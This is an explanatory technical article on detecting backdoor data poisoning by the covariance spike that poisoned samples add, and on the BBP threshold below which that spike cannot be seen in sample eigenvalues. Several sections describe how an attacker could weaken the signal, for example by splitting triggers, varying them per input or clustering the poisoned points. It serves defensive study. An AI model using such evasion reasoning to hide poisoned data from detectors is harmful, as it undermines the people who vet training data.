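# Poisoned data as a covariance spike, and the threshold for detecting it

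## Poisoned data, covariance and eigenvalues

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model in which an adversary inserts or modifies some of the training samples, according to the taxonomy published by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, corrupted software that generated signatures of computer worms. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), research has since moved from attacks that only lower a model's accuracy to targeted attacks, backdoors and the contamination of language-model data. NIST notes that an adversary with limited funds could control a fraction of the public datasets on which developers train large models.

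One defence is to look for the poison statistically before anyone relies on the model. If the poisoned examples differ on average from the clean ones, they stretch the data in one direction, which shows up in the covariance matrix, a table that records how the data vary. Random noise also stretches the data, especially when there are few data points and each has many coordinates. The poison therefore stands out only if the variance it adds exceeds a threshold, called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) threshold after the three mathematicians who proved in 2005 that it exists.

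### Two groups under one label

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model produce an output chosen by the attacker whenever an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. All other inputs produce the normal output. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a classifier for US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever it had a special sticker on it. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, so testing the model on ordinary images would not have revealed the backdoor. The attacker in that work also ran the training, but an attacker who controls only some of the data can get the same effect.

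The example used here comes from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), which looks for backdoors in the covariance of a network's features. It uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images per class. The attacker takes 250 pictures of planes, turns one pixel near the bottom right of each grey, labels them "bird" and adds them to the training set. Apart from the grey pixel, they look like the 5,000 pictures labelled "plane", so training reduces the network's error by associating the pixel with the label "bird". If the attack works, the network still recognises ordinary planes and birds, but it classifies a plane with the grey pixel as a bird.

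We now consider only the 5,250 images labelled "bird". They consist of two populations, 5,000 clean images of birds and 250 poisoned images of marked planes.

The poison fraction ε is the share of poisoned points among the points under examination, here 250/5,250, or 4.8%. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), a paper on backdoors, instead defines ε as the poisoned share of the whole training set, which for the same 250 images is 250/50,250, or 0.5% (both percentages are calculations). Examining the data one label at a time is useful because it raises the poison fraction almost tenfold.

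The clean and poisoned groups are not always so distinct. The grey-pixel attack is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker replaces the true label. In a clean-label attack, the marked picture really is a bird, so the poisoned group differs from the clean one only by the mark and any other changes the attacker made. Triggers can also change from one image to the next. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that many older data-cleaning tools work against a reused patch but work poorly against triggers that depend on the input. Describing the poisoned data as one compact group fits the reused patch best, because the same mark should push every poisoned point in roughly the same direction.

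### Why the test runs on representations

To speak of directions at all, each image has to become a list of numbers. Its pixel values are one such list. Another comes from the trained network, which processes an image in layers. Each layer computes a vector of activations from the vector before it, and Gu and colleagues write the step as

a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i),

where the weights w_i and biases b_i are learned and φ is a fixed non-linear function applied to each entry. The representation of an image is its vector of activations at some chosen layer, usually one of the last. To obtain representations, a defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every image with a given label through it and records the activations.

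Poisoned images are hard to detect from their pixels. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a one-pixel mark changes three of them, while pictures of birds differ from one another in pose, background and lighting. Tran and colleagues tried their test directly on the input images and found the signal too weak, but poisoned and clean images separated in the network's learned representations. Their explanation is that the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, so training amplifies whatever features respond to it. This is an unproven intuition, but it implies that how far apart the two groups lie depends on how well the network has learned the backdoor.

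*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) reported the same pattern for handwritten digits and traffic signs. The last-layer activations of a poisoned class formed two distinct clusters when plotted along their three directions of greatest variance, while those of a clean class did not.

### Variance along a direction

Suppose each data point has two coordinates and the points form an ellipse leaning up to the right. The mean, which is the average of all the points, is the centre of the ellipse. To find the variance along any direction, we draw a line through the centre in that direction and project each point perpendicularly onto it. The variance is the average squared distance from the projected points to the centre. It is larger along the length of the ellipse than across it.

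The covariance matrix Σ determines the variance in every direction. The variance along a vector u of length 1 is uᵀΣu. For example, if Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), the variance is 5 along both the horizontal and vertical axes. The off-diagonal 4 means that the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The variance is 5 + 4 = 9 along the diagonal that runs up to the right and 5 − 4 = 1 along the other diagonal.

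Those diagonals are the eigenvectors of the matrix, and 9 and 1 are its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction v that satisfies Σv = λv, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. The top eigenvalue is the largest variance in any direction. A covariance matrix for p coordinates has p eigenvectors at right angles to one another, each with its own eigenvalue.

If the cloud is round instead, the variance is the same in all directions and both eigenvalues are equal. Adding a second, much smaller round cloud off to one side increases the variance of the combined points along the line joining the two centres, but not at right angles to it. The top eigenvector of the combined covariance points along that line, and its eigenvalue is larger than before. A covariance test for poison checks for this increase.

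### The two-group model

The theory needs an exact version of the two clouds. Let μ be the clean mean and let Δ be the separation, the vector from the clean mean to the poisoned mean, with length ‖Δ‖. Each data point x is drawn independently:

- with probability 1 − ε it is clean, and x = μ + σz
- with probability ε it is poisoned, and x = μ + Δ + σz

Here z is a vector of p independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise variance σ² is therefore the same in every direction (the noise is isotropic) and for both groups.

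This model is a simplification. Tran and colleagues use the same mixture but assume only that neither group has variance above σ² in any direction. In the example, the clean points are birds and the poisoned ones are planes, and there is no particular reason to expect a network to scatter the two equally. But the stricter model gives exact answers that depend only on ε, ‖Δ‖, σ, p and the number of points n.

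A defender might want to know whether any poison is present, which points are poisoned, or whether the poison harms the model. A method that works for one of these questions may be useless for another.

Picking out suspect points does not show that the data is poisoned. The clustering method just described uses k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups around their centres. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* points out that k-means set to produce two groups will do so with or without poison, so a further step has to decide whether either group is suspicious. The removal procedure of Tran and colleagues likewise discards the highest-scoring points under every label, whether or not any are poisoned. It removes 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poisoned points from each label. With a maximum of 250 and ten labels,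 that is 10 × 375 = 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. Losing those images may be reasonable if it leaves a clean training set.

Knowing that poison is present also does not identify the poisoned points. Suppose that 200 of 4,000 points are poisoned, that the separation is 3.5σ, and that the defender knows its direction exactly. A cut halfway between the two means would flag about 192 of the poisoned points and about 152 clean ones (calculated from the Gaussian distribution), so nearly half of the flagged points would be clean.

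Harm is a property of the trained model. *LoRA as Oracle* gives two usual measures. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's label. The other measure is accuracy on unmodified inputs, which a backdoor should leave intact. Poisoned data can be present without making the backdoor fully effective. Tran and colleagues counted a backdoor as captured when the network misclassified roughly 90% or more of the marked test images. For the planes with the grey pixel, 500 poisoned images were enough to reach that rate, but 250 were not. NIST describes a trade-off between the success of an attack and the ease of detecting it, since data cleaning works better when the attacker controls a relatively large part of the data.

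The BBP threshold mainly concerns the presence of a second group in the data, whether or not that group is poison. In an unpoisoned dataset, photographs of birds in flight and photographs of birds on the ground could also form two groups.

### What a finite sample does to the eigenvalues

So far "the covariance" has meant the population covariance, that of the distribution itself, which one could compute exactly only from unlimited data. A defender has n points and computes the sample covariance

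S = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ,

where x̄ is the average of the n points and the sum runs over all of them. When p is small and n is large, the eigenvalues of S are close to those of the population. When p is comparable to n they are not, even if n is in the thousands.

The running example has n = 4,000 data points with one label, each with a representation of p = 1,000 activations, and noise variance σ² = 1. The aspect ratio γ = p/n is 0.25. Without poison, the population covariance is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and all 1,000 of its eigenvalues equal 1.

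Each entry of the sample covariance is fairly accurate. An off-diagonal entry should be 0 and is typically off by 1/√4,000, or about 0.016. But there are a million entries, and their squared errors add up to about p²/n = 1,000,000/4,000 = 250. This total equals the sum of (λ − 1)² over the 1,000 sample eigenvalues λ, by a standard identity of linear algebra. The average squared error per eigenvalue is therefore about 0.25, so a typical eigenvalue differs from its true value of 1 by about 0.5. With 10 activations instead of 1,000, and the same 4,000 points, the typical difference would be about 0.05.

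The largest sample eigenvalue of pure noise tends to (1 + √γ)² and the smallest to (1 − √γ)², although every true eigenvalue is 1. In the running example these limits are 2.25 and 0.25, so data that vary equally in all directions appear to vary nine times as much in one direction as in another. *Spectrum of deformed random matrices and free probability* (Capitaine and Donati-Martin, 2016) states both limits for noise with independent entries and a finite fourth moment, so the noise need not be Gaussian. *Spectrum estimation for large dimensional covariance matrices using random matrix theory* (El Karoui, 2018) uses the upper limit, which is 4 when there are as many coordinates as data points, to show how badly classical intuition can fail. The other sample eigenvalues fill the range between the two limits without obvious gaps, and El Karoui warns that the usual plot of sample eigenvalues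 in decreasing order becomes deceptive.

Practically every clean dataset of this size has a top sample eigenvalue close to 2.25, so the value isn't the result of an unlucky sample. Johnstone and Paul (2018), in *PCA in High Dimensions*, give the scale on which the top eigenvalue of pure noise fluctuates, which is about 0.01 for the running example.

The excess comes from choosing the direction after seeing the data. Along any direction fixed in advance, the sample variance of the 4,000 points would be about 1, with a standard error of √(2/n) ≈ 0.022. The top eigenvector is the direction in which the sample varies most, and in 1,000 dimensions there are vastly many directions to choose from. If the defender drew 4,000 fresh clean points and measured their variance along that same eigenvector, it would be about 1. A top eigenvalue of 2.24 in the original sample is therefore not evidence of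 poisoning, even though it is more than twice the true variance in every direction.

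## How a poisoned group adds a spike to the covariance

The effect of the poison is easiest to calculate in the population covariance, which has no sampling noise. The poisoned group adds variance ℓ = ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line joining the two means, and this extra variance is the spike.

### The derivation

Covariance measures deviations from the overall mean m, so the first step is to find m. A share 1 − ε of the points has mean μ and a share ε has mean μ + Δ, which gives

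m = (1 − ε)μ + ε(μ + Δ) = μ + εΔ.

The overall mean therefore lies εΔ from the clean mean and (1 − ε)Δ from the poisoned mean. When 5% of the data is poisoned, the overall mean is 19 times closer to the clean mean than to the poisoned mean.

For a clean point, x − m = (x − μ) − εΔ. The part in brackets is random and averages to zero, while εΔ is fixed. Multiplying x − m by its transpose and averaging over the clean group makes the cross terms vanish:

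E[(x − m)(x − m)ᵀ | clean] = Σ_clean + ε²ΔΔᵀ.

For a poisoned point, x − m = (x − μ − Δ) + (1 − ε)Δ, and the same step gives

E[(x − m)(x − m)ᵀ | poisoned] = Σ_poison + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ.

The covariance of the whole is the average of these two matrices, weighted by the size of each group. The clean group contributes (1 − ε)ε²ΔΔᵀ and the poisoned group ε(1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ. Both have the factor ε(1 − ε), and the remaining factors, ε and 1 − ε, add up to 1. Hence

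Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The derivation uses only means and covariances, so it holds for any two groups with finite variance, Gaussian or not. Verzelen and Arias-Castro (2014), in *Detection and Feature Selection in Sparse Mixture Models*, give the version for two groups with equal covariance. Tran and colleagues derive the general form in an appendix. Their line for the poisoned group mistakenly subtracts the poisoned mean instead of the overall mean, which, read literally, would leave no ΔΔᵀ term, but their final formula is correct. They define Δ as running from the poisoned mean to the clean one, but changing the sign of Δ doesn't change ΔΔᵀ.

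The poisoned group is small, but it contributes a fraction 1 − ε of the spike. With 5% poison, the 200 poisoned points account for 95% of the spike and the 3,800 clean points for the other 5%. The squared distance along the spike direction, which Tran and colleagues use as their score, therefore tends to be highest for poisoned points.

### One direction and one eigenvalue

In the running example ΔΔᵀ has a million entries, but its rank is only one. Multiplying it by a vector u gives (Δᵀu)Δ, so every output lies on the line through Δ. If u is at right angles to Δ, the output is zero, so p − 1 of the eigenvalues are zero. If u is the unit vector along Δ, the output is ‖Δ‖²u. The only nonzero eigenvalue of ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ is therefore ℓ = ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖².

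When both groups have noise variance σ² in every direction, the first two terms of the formula add up to σ² times the identity matrix. Adding this matrix raises every eigenvalue by σ² without changing the eigenvectors. The top population eigenvalue is then σ² + ℓ, with its eigenvector along Δ, and the other p − 1 eigenvalues equal σ².

As an example with two coordinates, let σ² = 1, ε = 0.2 and Δ = (3, 4), which has length 5. Then ε(1 − ε) = 0.16 and ℓ = 0.16 × 25 = 4. The covariance matrix has rows (2.44, 1.92) and (1.92, 3.56), and its eigenvalues are 5 and 1.

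In the running example, 200 poisoned points at distance 3.5 give ℓ = 0.0475 × 12.25 ≈ 0.58, so the top population eigenvalue is 1.58 and the other 999 are 1. The variance along a direction at an angle θ to Δ rises by only ℓcos²θ. If Δ is spread evenly over the 1,000 activations, the variance of each activation rises by about 0.0006, far less than the standard error of 0.022 in estimating it from 4,000 points (both figures are calculated), so a defender who checked the activations one at a time would find nothing unusual.

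### The same split in a sample

The algebra also works for a fixed set of n points. Let ε̂ be the realised poison fraction, the number of poisoned points divided by n. Let S_clean and S_poison be the sample covariances of the two groups, each computed around the group's own average and divided by the group's own size, and let D be the poisoned average minus the clean average. Then

S = (1 − ε̂)S_clean + ε̂S_poison + ε̂(1 − ε̂)DDᵀ.

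This equation is exact for every dataset. Statisticians call the first two terms the within-group scatter and the last the between-group scatter. If each of 4,000 points were poisoned independently with probability 5%, the number of poisoned points would typically differ from 200 by about 14. If an attacker instead inserts exactly 200 poisoned points, ε̂ is fixed at 5%.

The noise in D matters more, because D estimates Δ from only 200 poisoned points. Each of its 1,000 coordinates has an error with variance 1/200 + 1/3,800, and together they add about 5.3 to the squared length. ‖D‖² is therefore about 17.5 on average, against 12.25 for ‖Δ‖², and D typically points about 33 degrees away from Δ. The noise raises the eigenvalue of the between-group scatter from about 0.58 to 0.83. This increase of 0.25 equals pσ²/n, or γσ², for any poison fraction, and randomly dividing clean data into two groups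 would produce the same amount. All these figures are calculated from the model.

The within-group scatter is also noisy. The poisoned group has 200 points in 1,000 dimensions, so S_poison has at most 199 nonzero eigenvalues. By the formula for pure noise, the largest is near (1 + √5)² ≈ 10.5, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. Adding ℓ to the largest noise eigenvalue therefore does not give the top eigenvalue of S, and finding how the terms combine requires the BBP theory.

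Tran and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming more data. Their finite-sample result requires n to be at least of order (p log n)/ε, which is enough for the sample covariance of each group to be close to its population value. In the running example, (p log n)/ε is about 166,000, ignoring the unspecified constant, but there are only 4,000 points.

### What the size of the spike leaves open

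When ε is small, ε(1 − ε) is nearly ε, so doubling the poison nearly doubles the spike. Going from 1% to 2% multiplies the spike by 1.98, and going from 10% to 20% multiplies it by 1.78. The spike is largest at ε = 1/2 and then shrinks, because swapping the sizes of the two groups leaves the covariance unchanged. The spike also grows with the square of the distance ‖Δ‖, so an attacker who halves ‖Δ‖ can use about four times as much poison for the same spike.

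The covariance determines only the product of ε(1 − ε) and ‖Δ‖². The three mixtures below have the same spike and, if their shifts point in the same direction, the same population covariance. All values are calculated for the two-group model with σ = 1. The last column gives the skewness of the data projected onto Δ, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation.

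| Poison fraction | Poisoned points among 4,000 | Separation | Spike | Skewness along Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 10 | 0.99 | 3.46 |
| 10% | 400 | 3.32 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

These mixtures need different responses. When the means are 10 apart, a defender who knows the direction between them can separate the groups almost perfectly by cutting halfway. When they are 3.32 apart, the same cut would miss about 19 of the 400 poisoned points and flag about 174 clean ones.

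The shape of the projected data can distinguish the cases. Forty points at distance 10 form a small clump far out on one side, while 400 points at distance 3.32 form a thick shoulder. The third central moment along Δ is ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε)‖Δ‖³, which combines ε and ‖Δ‖ differently from the variance. In this model, measuring both moments determines ε and ‖Δ‖ if the direction is known. Verzelen and Arias-Castro find the same factor, ε(1 − ε)|1 − 2ε|, in the strength of their skewness tests.

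Skewness is zero when the two groups are equal in size, so Verzelen and Arias-Castro use the fourth moment or the average absolute deviation for that case. The fourth-moment test detects unusually light tails, so it works only when the smaller group makes up more than about 21% of the data. Below that share, which is the usual case in poisoning, the smaller group makes the tails heavier. All these tests search over directions, and Verzelen and Arias-Castro warn that they are very hard to compute even for moderate p. A defender with a good estimate of the direction of Δ from the top eigenvector could instead examine only the projection onto that direction.

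A spike can also appear when there is only one group. A single Gaussian cloud with variance σ² + ℓ along one direction and σ² along the others has the same covariance as the mixtures in the table. Verzelen and Arias-Castro conclude that looking for unusually large eigenvalues is meaningless for finding clusters when the within-group covariance is unknown. If this covariance, Σ₀, is known, they first rescale the data so that the within-group covariance becomes the identity. The spike in the rescaled data is ε(1 − ε)ΔᵀΣ₀⁻¹Δ, so a shift of a given size produces a larger spike along a direction in which clean points vary little.

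Li, Li and Yao (2026), in *Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean*, propose a way to tell a spike caused by a second mean from one caused by an elongated cloud. They run principal component analysis (PCA), which computes the top eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance, then add an artificial shift to some or all of the points and run it again. Eigenvalues caused by shifted means move by an amount that does not shrink as the sample grows, while those caused by the covariance within the groups move only by about 1/√n, where n is the number of points. In simulations with 900 dimensions and 1,000 points, the method recovered the main direction of the uncontaminated data with an alignment above 95%, where 100% means the same direction.

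The method is meant to repair PCA, and the proof assumes that the unwanted shift points in a random direction independent of the clean data. This assumption may not hold for a backdoor, because a trigger's shift depends on features the network learned from those data.

### A poisoned group with its own spread

The general formula allows the poisoned points to have a different variance from the clean ones. If their variance is τ² in every direction, the common level of the eigenvalues becomes (1 − ε)σ² + ετ², and the spike adds to that level. With 5% poison, σ = 1 and τ = 2, the level rises from 1 to 1.15.

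An attacker might try to cancel the spike by packing the poisoned points closely together along Δ. If their variance in that direction is s², the variance of the whole dataset along Δ exceeds σ² by

ε[(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² + s² − σ²].

Even setting s = 0 reduces the excess by only εσ², from 0.58 to 0.53 in the running example. Cancelling it completely requires ‖Δ‖ to be no more than σ/√(1 − ε), or 1.03σ at 5% poison. Verzelen and Arias-Castro construct a mixture of two equal groups whose overall covariance is exactly the identity, but they do so by reducing the variance of both groups along the line between the means. An attacker who controls only the poisoned points cannot do this, because it would require changing the clean points too.

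Unequal covariances can also turn the top eigenvector away from Δ. Tran and colleagues bound the angle θ between them when neither group has variance above σ² in any direction. The variance along Δ is at least ℓ, so the top eigenvalue is too. The variance along the top eigenvector is at most σ² + ℓcos²θ, so cos²θ is at least 1 − σ²/ℓ. Under the condition of their theorem, ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, cos²θ is at least 2/3, so the angle is at most about 35 degrees. The bound gives no information when the spike is smaller than σ².

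### Several triggers

An attacker can also use more than one trigger. Let trigger k mark a share ε_k of the points and shift them by Δ_k, and let a = Σ_k ε_kΔ_k be the resulting shift of the overall mean. The matrix added to the covariance is then

Σ_k ε_kΔ_kΔ_kᵀ − aaᵀ.

If the shifts are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), this matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue for each trigger. Verzelen and Arias-Castro count the clean group too, so they state the result as K groups giving K − 1 extra directions. Li and colleagues find one spike per shifted group, of size π_i‖m_i‖², where π_i is the group's share and m_i its shift. The factor 1 − π_i is absent because they measure deviations from the clean mean, which they set to zero, rather than from the overall mean. Omitting this factor changes the spike little at a 5% share but doubles it for two equal groups.

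Splitting the poisoned points between two triggers makes each spike smaller. Suppose the 200 poisoned points of the running example carry two triggers, 100 points each, whose shifts have length 3.5 and are at right angles. The formula then gives two spikes, of 0.31 and 0.29, instead of one of 0.58. Their eigenvectors point along the difference and the sum of the two shifts, so neither points along the shift of a single poisoned group. The split also has a drawback for the attacker, because the network has half as many examples from which to learn each trigger.

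Linearly dependent shifts produce fewer spikes. If the network represents two different marks by the same feature, both groups move along one line and add one spike. Two exactly opposite shifts also add one spike. With 100 points at +Δ and 100 at −Δ, the overall mean does not move, but the variance along Δ rises by ε‖Δ‖², or 0.61 in the running example.

If the trigger changes from image to image, each poisoned point may have its own shift. In the formula, Δ is then the average shift, and the variation around it becomes part of Σ_poison. In the extreme case, the 200 shifts, each of length 3.5, average to zero and are spread evenly across all 1,000 dimensions. The poison then adds 0.05 × 12.25/1,000, or about 0.0006, to the variance in every direction.

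### Poison that changes the spread but not the mean

If Δ = 0, the rank-one term disappears and the covariance is (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison. For example, suppose the poisoned points are centred on the clean mean but have twice the standard deviation in every direction. At 5% poison, all the population eigenvalues are then 1.15, so no direction stands out, however many points the defender collects.

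*Spectral analysis of the Gram matrix of mixture models* (Benaych-Georges and Couillet, 2015) studies finite samples from mixtures of Gaussian groups that all have mean zero and differ only in covariance. It proves that as the dimension and the number of points grow together, the sample eigenvalues stay within or close to a range determined by the group covariances and sizes, with no outliers. A change in spread still alters that range, so a defender who knew exactly what clean data look like could notice the poison.

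Under the theorem, a poison that leaves the mean unchanged can still be visible, because a group's covariance may itself have one direction of large variance, and the predicted range takes that direction into account. For example, the 100 points at +Δ and 100 at −Δ, treated as a single poisoned group, have no mean shift, but they add more variance along Δ than 200 points shifted the same way.

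## When the spike shows in the sample eigenvalues

The poison's eigenvalue, σ² + ℓ, is the largest in the population covariance. In a sample, noise spreads the other eigenvalues over a range. The poison's eigenvalue may lie above that range, where a defender can see it, or be lost within it.

### The range of the noise eigenvalues

Suppose p and n both grow while their ratio γ = p/n stays fixed. The sample eigenvalues of pure noise then settle into a fixed distribution, which Marchenko and Pastur derived in 1967. When γ is at most 1, its density is

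f(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγσ²x) for x between a and b,

where a = σ²(1 − √γ)² and b = σ²(1 + √γ)². The interval from a to b, which is 0.25 to 2.25 in the running example, is the bulk, and b is its edge. The average of the eigenvalues is still σ².

Near the edge, the density falls to zero in proportion to the square root of the distance to the edge, so few eigenvalues lie there. In the running example, only about 34 of the 1,000 eigenvalues are above 2 (calculated from the density).

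A single spike leaves this distribution unchanged. The poison adds a rank-one matrix to the data matrix, and *The Singular Values and Vectors of Low Rank Perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2012) uses a classical inequality for such changes. After the change, the second-largest eigenvalue lies between the largest and third-largest eigenvalues of the noise alone, the third-largest lies between the second and fourth, and so on. The inequality sets no upper limit on the largest eigenvalue, so only the largest can leave the bulk.

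### The transition

Whether the top eigenvalue does leave depends on how ℓ compares with the BBP threshold, σ²√γ. Sakuma and Valeau (2026), in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, give the known result in this form:

- if ℓ > σ²√γ, the top sample eigenvalue tends to (σ² + ℓ)(1 + γσ²/ℓ)
- if ℓ ≤ σ²√γ, it tends to the edge σ²(1 + √γ)², exactly as it would without poison

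The second limit does not contain ℓ, so in large samples the position of the top eigenvalue carries no trace of the poison.

In the running example the threshold is 0.5. The table gives the limits for 5% poison, calculated from the two formulas.

| Separation | Spike | Top population eigenvalue | Limit of the top sample eigenvalue | Distance above the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.43 | 2.25 | 0 |
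| 3.5 | 0.58 | 1.58 | 2.26 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.76 | 2.34 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 2.19 | 2.65 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 1.71 | 2.71 | 3.11 | 0.86 |

The poison shows as an outlier among the sample eigenvalues if its population eigenvalue exceeds σ²(1 + √γ), here 1.5. The population eigenvalue can be below the edge at 2.25 because noise raises the poison's sample eigenvalue too. With a separation of 3, the population has 43% more variance along Δ than in any direction at right angles to it, so its eigenvalue is 1.43 and the poison doesn't show in the top sample eigenvalue. With a separation of 4, the population eigenvalue is 1.76 and there is an outlier at 2.34.

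For σ = 1, subtracting the edge from the outlier formula gives

(1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ) − (1 + √γ)² = ℓ + γ/ℓ − 2√γ = (ℓ − √γ)²/ℓ.

The top eigenvalue's height above the edge depends on the square of the distance between the spike and the threshold, so a spike just above the threshold barely shows. A spike of 0.55, which is 10% above the threshold, puts the top eigenvalue less than 0.005 above the edge, while a spike of 1, twice the threshold, puts it 0.25 above. The squared cosine of the angle between the top eigenvector and Δ tends to zero when the spike is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, it tends to (1 − γσ⁴/ℓ²)/(1 + γσ²/ℓ), which is 0.43 at a separation of 4.

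A defender who finds an outlier at λ can also work backwards. For σ = 1 the spike is

ℓ = ½[λ − 1 − γ + √((λ − 1 − γ)² − 4γ)].

An outlier at 2.34 gives a spike of about 0.76. Subtracting the noise variance from the eigenvalue would suggest 1.34, nearly twice as much.

### Why the threshold has this value

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) obtained the critical value from a long calculation in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, and wrote that they did not yet have an intuitive reason for it. Physicists had already found the same transition by a non-rigorous method. They called it retarded learning because nothing can be learned about the direction until there are enough data. Nadler (2008) derived the transition with linear algebra in *Finite Sample Approximation Results for Principal Component Analysis*.

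Nadler begins with a rough estimate. A strong spike has a sample eigenvalue of about σ² + ℓ + γσ², where the last term is the amount by which noise raises the eigenvalue of the between-group scatter (0.25 in the running example). The spike should disappear when this value falls to the edge:

σ² + ℓ + γσ² = σ²(1 + 2√γ + γ), so ℓ = 2σ²√γ.

The estimate scales correctly with σ, p and n but is twice the true threshold. In the running example, it gives a threshold of 1. The error comes from assuming that the spike is strong, which omits a term γσ⁴/ℓ that matters when the spike is weak.

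The exact argument keeps that term. Let σ = 1, and choose axes so that the first lies along Δ and the other p − 1 are at right angles to it. The first coordinate of the data contains all of the poison and has variance 1 + ℓ. The others are pure noise with variance 1. Their own sample covariance is a noise matrix of size p − 1, whose eigenvalues λ₂, …, λ_p follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Turning the noise axes to the eigenvectors of this matrix brings the whole sample covariance into the form

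| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | b₂ | … | b_p |
| b₂ | λ₂ | … | 0 |
| … | … | … | … |
| b_p | 0 | … | λ_p |

which mathematicians call an arrowhead matrix. The corner entry s is the sample variance along Δ, close to 1 + ℓ. Each b_j is the sample covariance between the first coordinate and one of the noise coordinates. The true covariance is zero, but b_j is not exactly zero in a finite sample.

Let λ be an eigenvalue of this matrix and v its eigenvector. Row j of the equation Sv = λv is b_jv₁ + λ_jv_j = λv_j, which gives v_j = b_jv₁/(λ − λ_j). Putting this into the first row and dividing by v₁ gives

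λ = s + Σ_j b_j²/(λ − λ_j).

When λ lies above the bulk, every term of the sum is positive, so the accidental correlations with the noise raise λ above s. The noise eigenvalues closest to λ raise it most.

The size of b_j follows from its definition as the average, over n points, of the product of two independent coordinates. Its mean is zero and, given the noise coordinates, its variance is (1 + ℓ)λ_j/n. There are about p = γn terms, so in the limit the equation becomes

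λ = (1 + ℓ)(1 + H(λ)),

where H(λ) is γ times the average of x/(λ − x) over the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Two properties of H are enough to solve it. At the edge H equals √γ, and it falls steadily towards zero as λ increases. Above the edge it also satisfies λH = (1 + H)(γ + H), which generalises the integral that Nadler evaluates for p = n.

Substituting λ = (1 + ℓ)(1 + H) into this identity and cancelling the factor 1 + H gives (1 + ℓ)H = γ + H, so H = γ/ℓ. Above the edge, H is smaller than √γ, so an outlier can exist only if γ/ℓ < √γ, which means ℓ > √γ. The outlier's position is (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ). For general σ, dividing the data by σ turns the condition into ℓ > σ²√γ.

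The outlier formula applies only above the threshold. For a spike of 0.25 in the running example, it would give 2.5, which is the correct position for a spike of 1. The bound on H excludes such weak spikes. Nadler writes that the solution is the largest eigenvalue only if it exceeds the edge, but almost every spike meets that condition. The formula's value minus the edge is (ℓ − √γ)²/ℓ, which is never negative.

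A threshold exists because the noise eigenvalues thin out towards the upper edge, which keeps H finite there. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that if the density of the noise eigenvalues did not fall to zero at that edge, there would be no threshold. In their extreme example, the noise is a random rotation matrix. All its singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues of the matrix times its transpose) equal 1, and a rank-one addition of any size separates the largest from the rest.

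### Which theorem covers poisoned data

The theorem that gave the threshold its name is about complex Gaussian data, in which every coordinate has a real and an imaginary part, so it does not strictly apply to the two-group model. Baik and colleagues write M for the number of samples, N for the number of variables and γ² for M/N, so their γ is √(n/p), which is 2 in the running example. Their ℓ₁ is the top population eigenvalue, which is 1 + ℓ in the notation here. Their critical value ℓ₁ = 1 + 1/γ is therefore 1 + √(p/n), or 1.5, which is again a spike of 0.5. Their theorem assumes at least as many samples as variables.

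They conjectured that real data have the same critical value. Baik and Silverstein proved the limits for real data in 2006. Bloemendal and Virág (2011), in *Limits of spiked random matrices I*, proved a finer result for one spike in real Gaussian data, including the distribution of the top eigenvalue at and below the threshold. Below it, the top eigenvalue has the same limit as in clean data and varies around that limit in the same way.

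Each point is either poisoned or clean, so its position along Δ is either ‖Δ‖ or 0, plus noise, and the data are not Gaussian in that direction. The theorem of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi does not require them to be, because it treats the signal as a fixed low-rank matrix and only the noise as random.

To apply it, let y_i be 1 if point i is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. With ε̂ again the realised poison fraction, subtracting the sample mean from each point gives

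x_i − x̄ = (y_i − ε̂)Δ + σ(z_i − z̄).

Write these n vectors as the columns of a matrix and divide it by σ√n. The first term becomes a fixed matrix in which every column is a multiple of Δ, so its rank is one. Its only nonzero singular value, θ, is the length of Δ times the length of the vector of centred labels, divided by σ√n. Since Σ(y_i − ε̂)² = nε̂(1 − ε̂),

θ² = ε̂(1 − ε̂)‖Δ‖²/σ² = ℓ/σ²,

with ℓ computed from the realised poison fraction. For such a matrix plus Gaussian noise, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove that the largest singular value separates from the others if θ > γ^(1/4). Squaring both sides gives ℓ > σ²√γ. Their limit for the singular value, squared and multiplied by σ², is the outlier formula above.

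Centring also makes the noise vectors dependent, because the centred vectors z_i − z̄ add up to zero. For Gaussian noise, this is equivalent to losing exactly one data point. A rotation of the n columns turns the centred noise into n − 1 independent columns and a column of zeros, and the centred labels lie entirely within those n − 1 columns. The running example therefore behaves like 3,999 points with a known mean.

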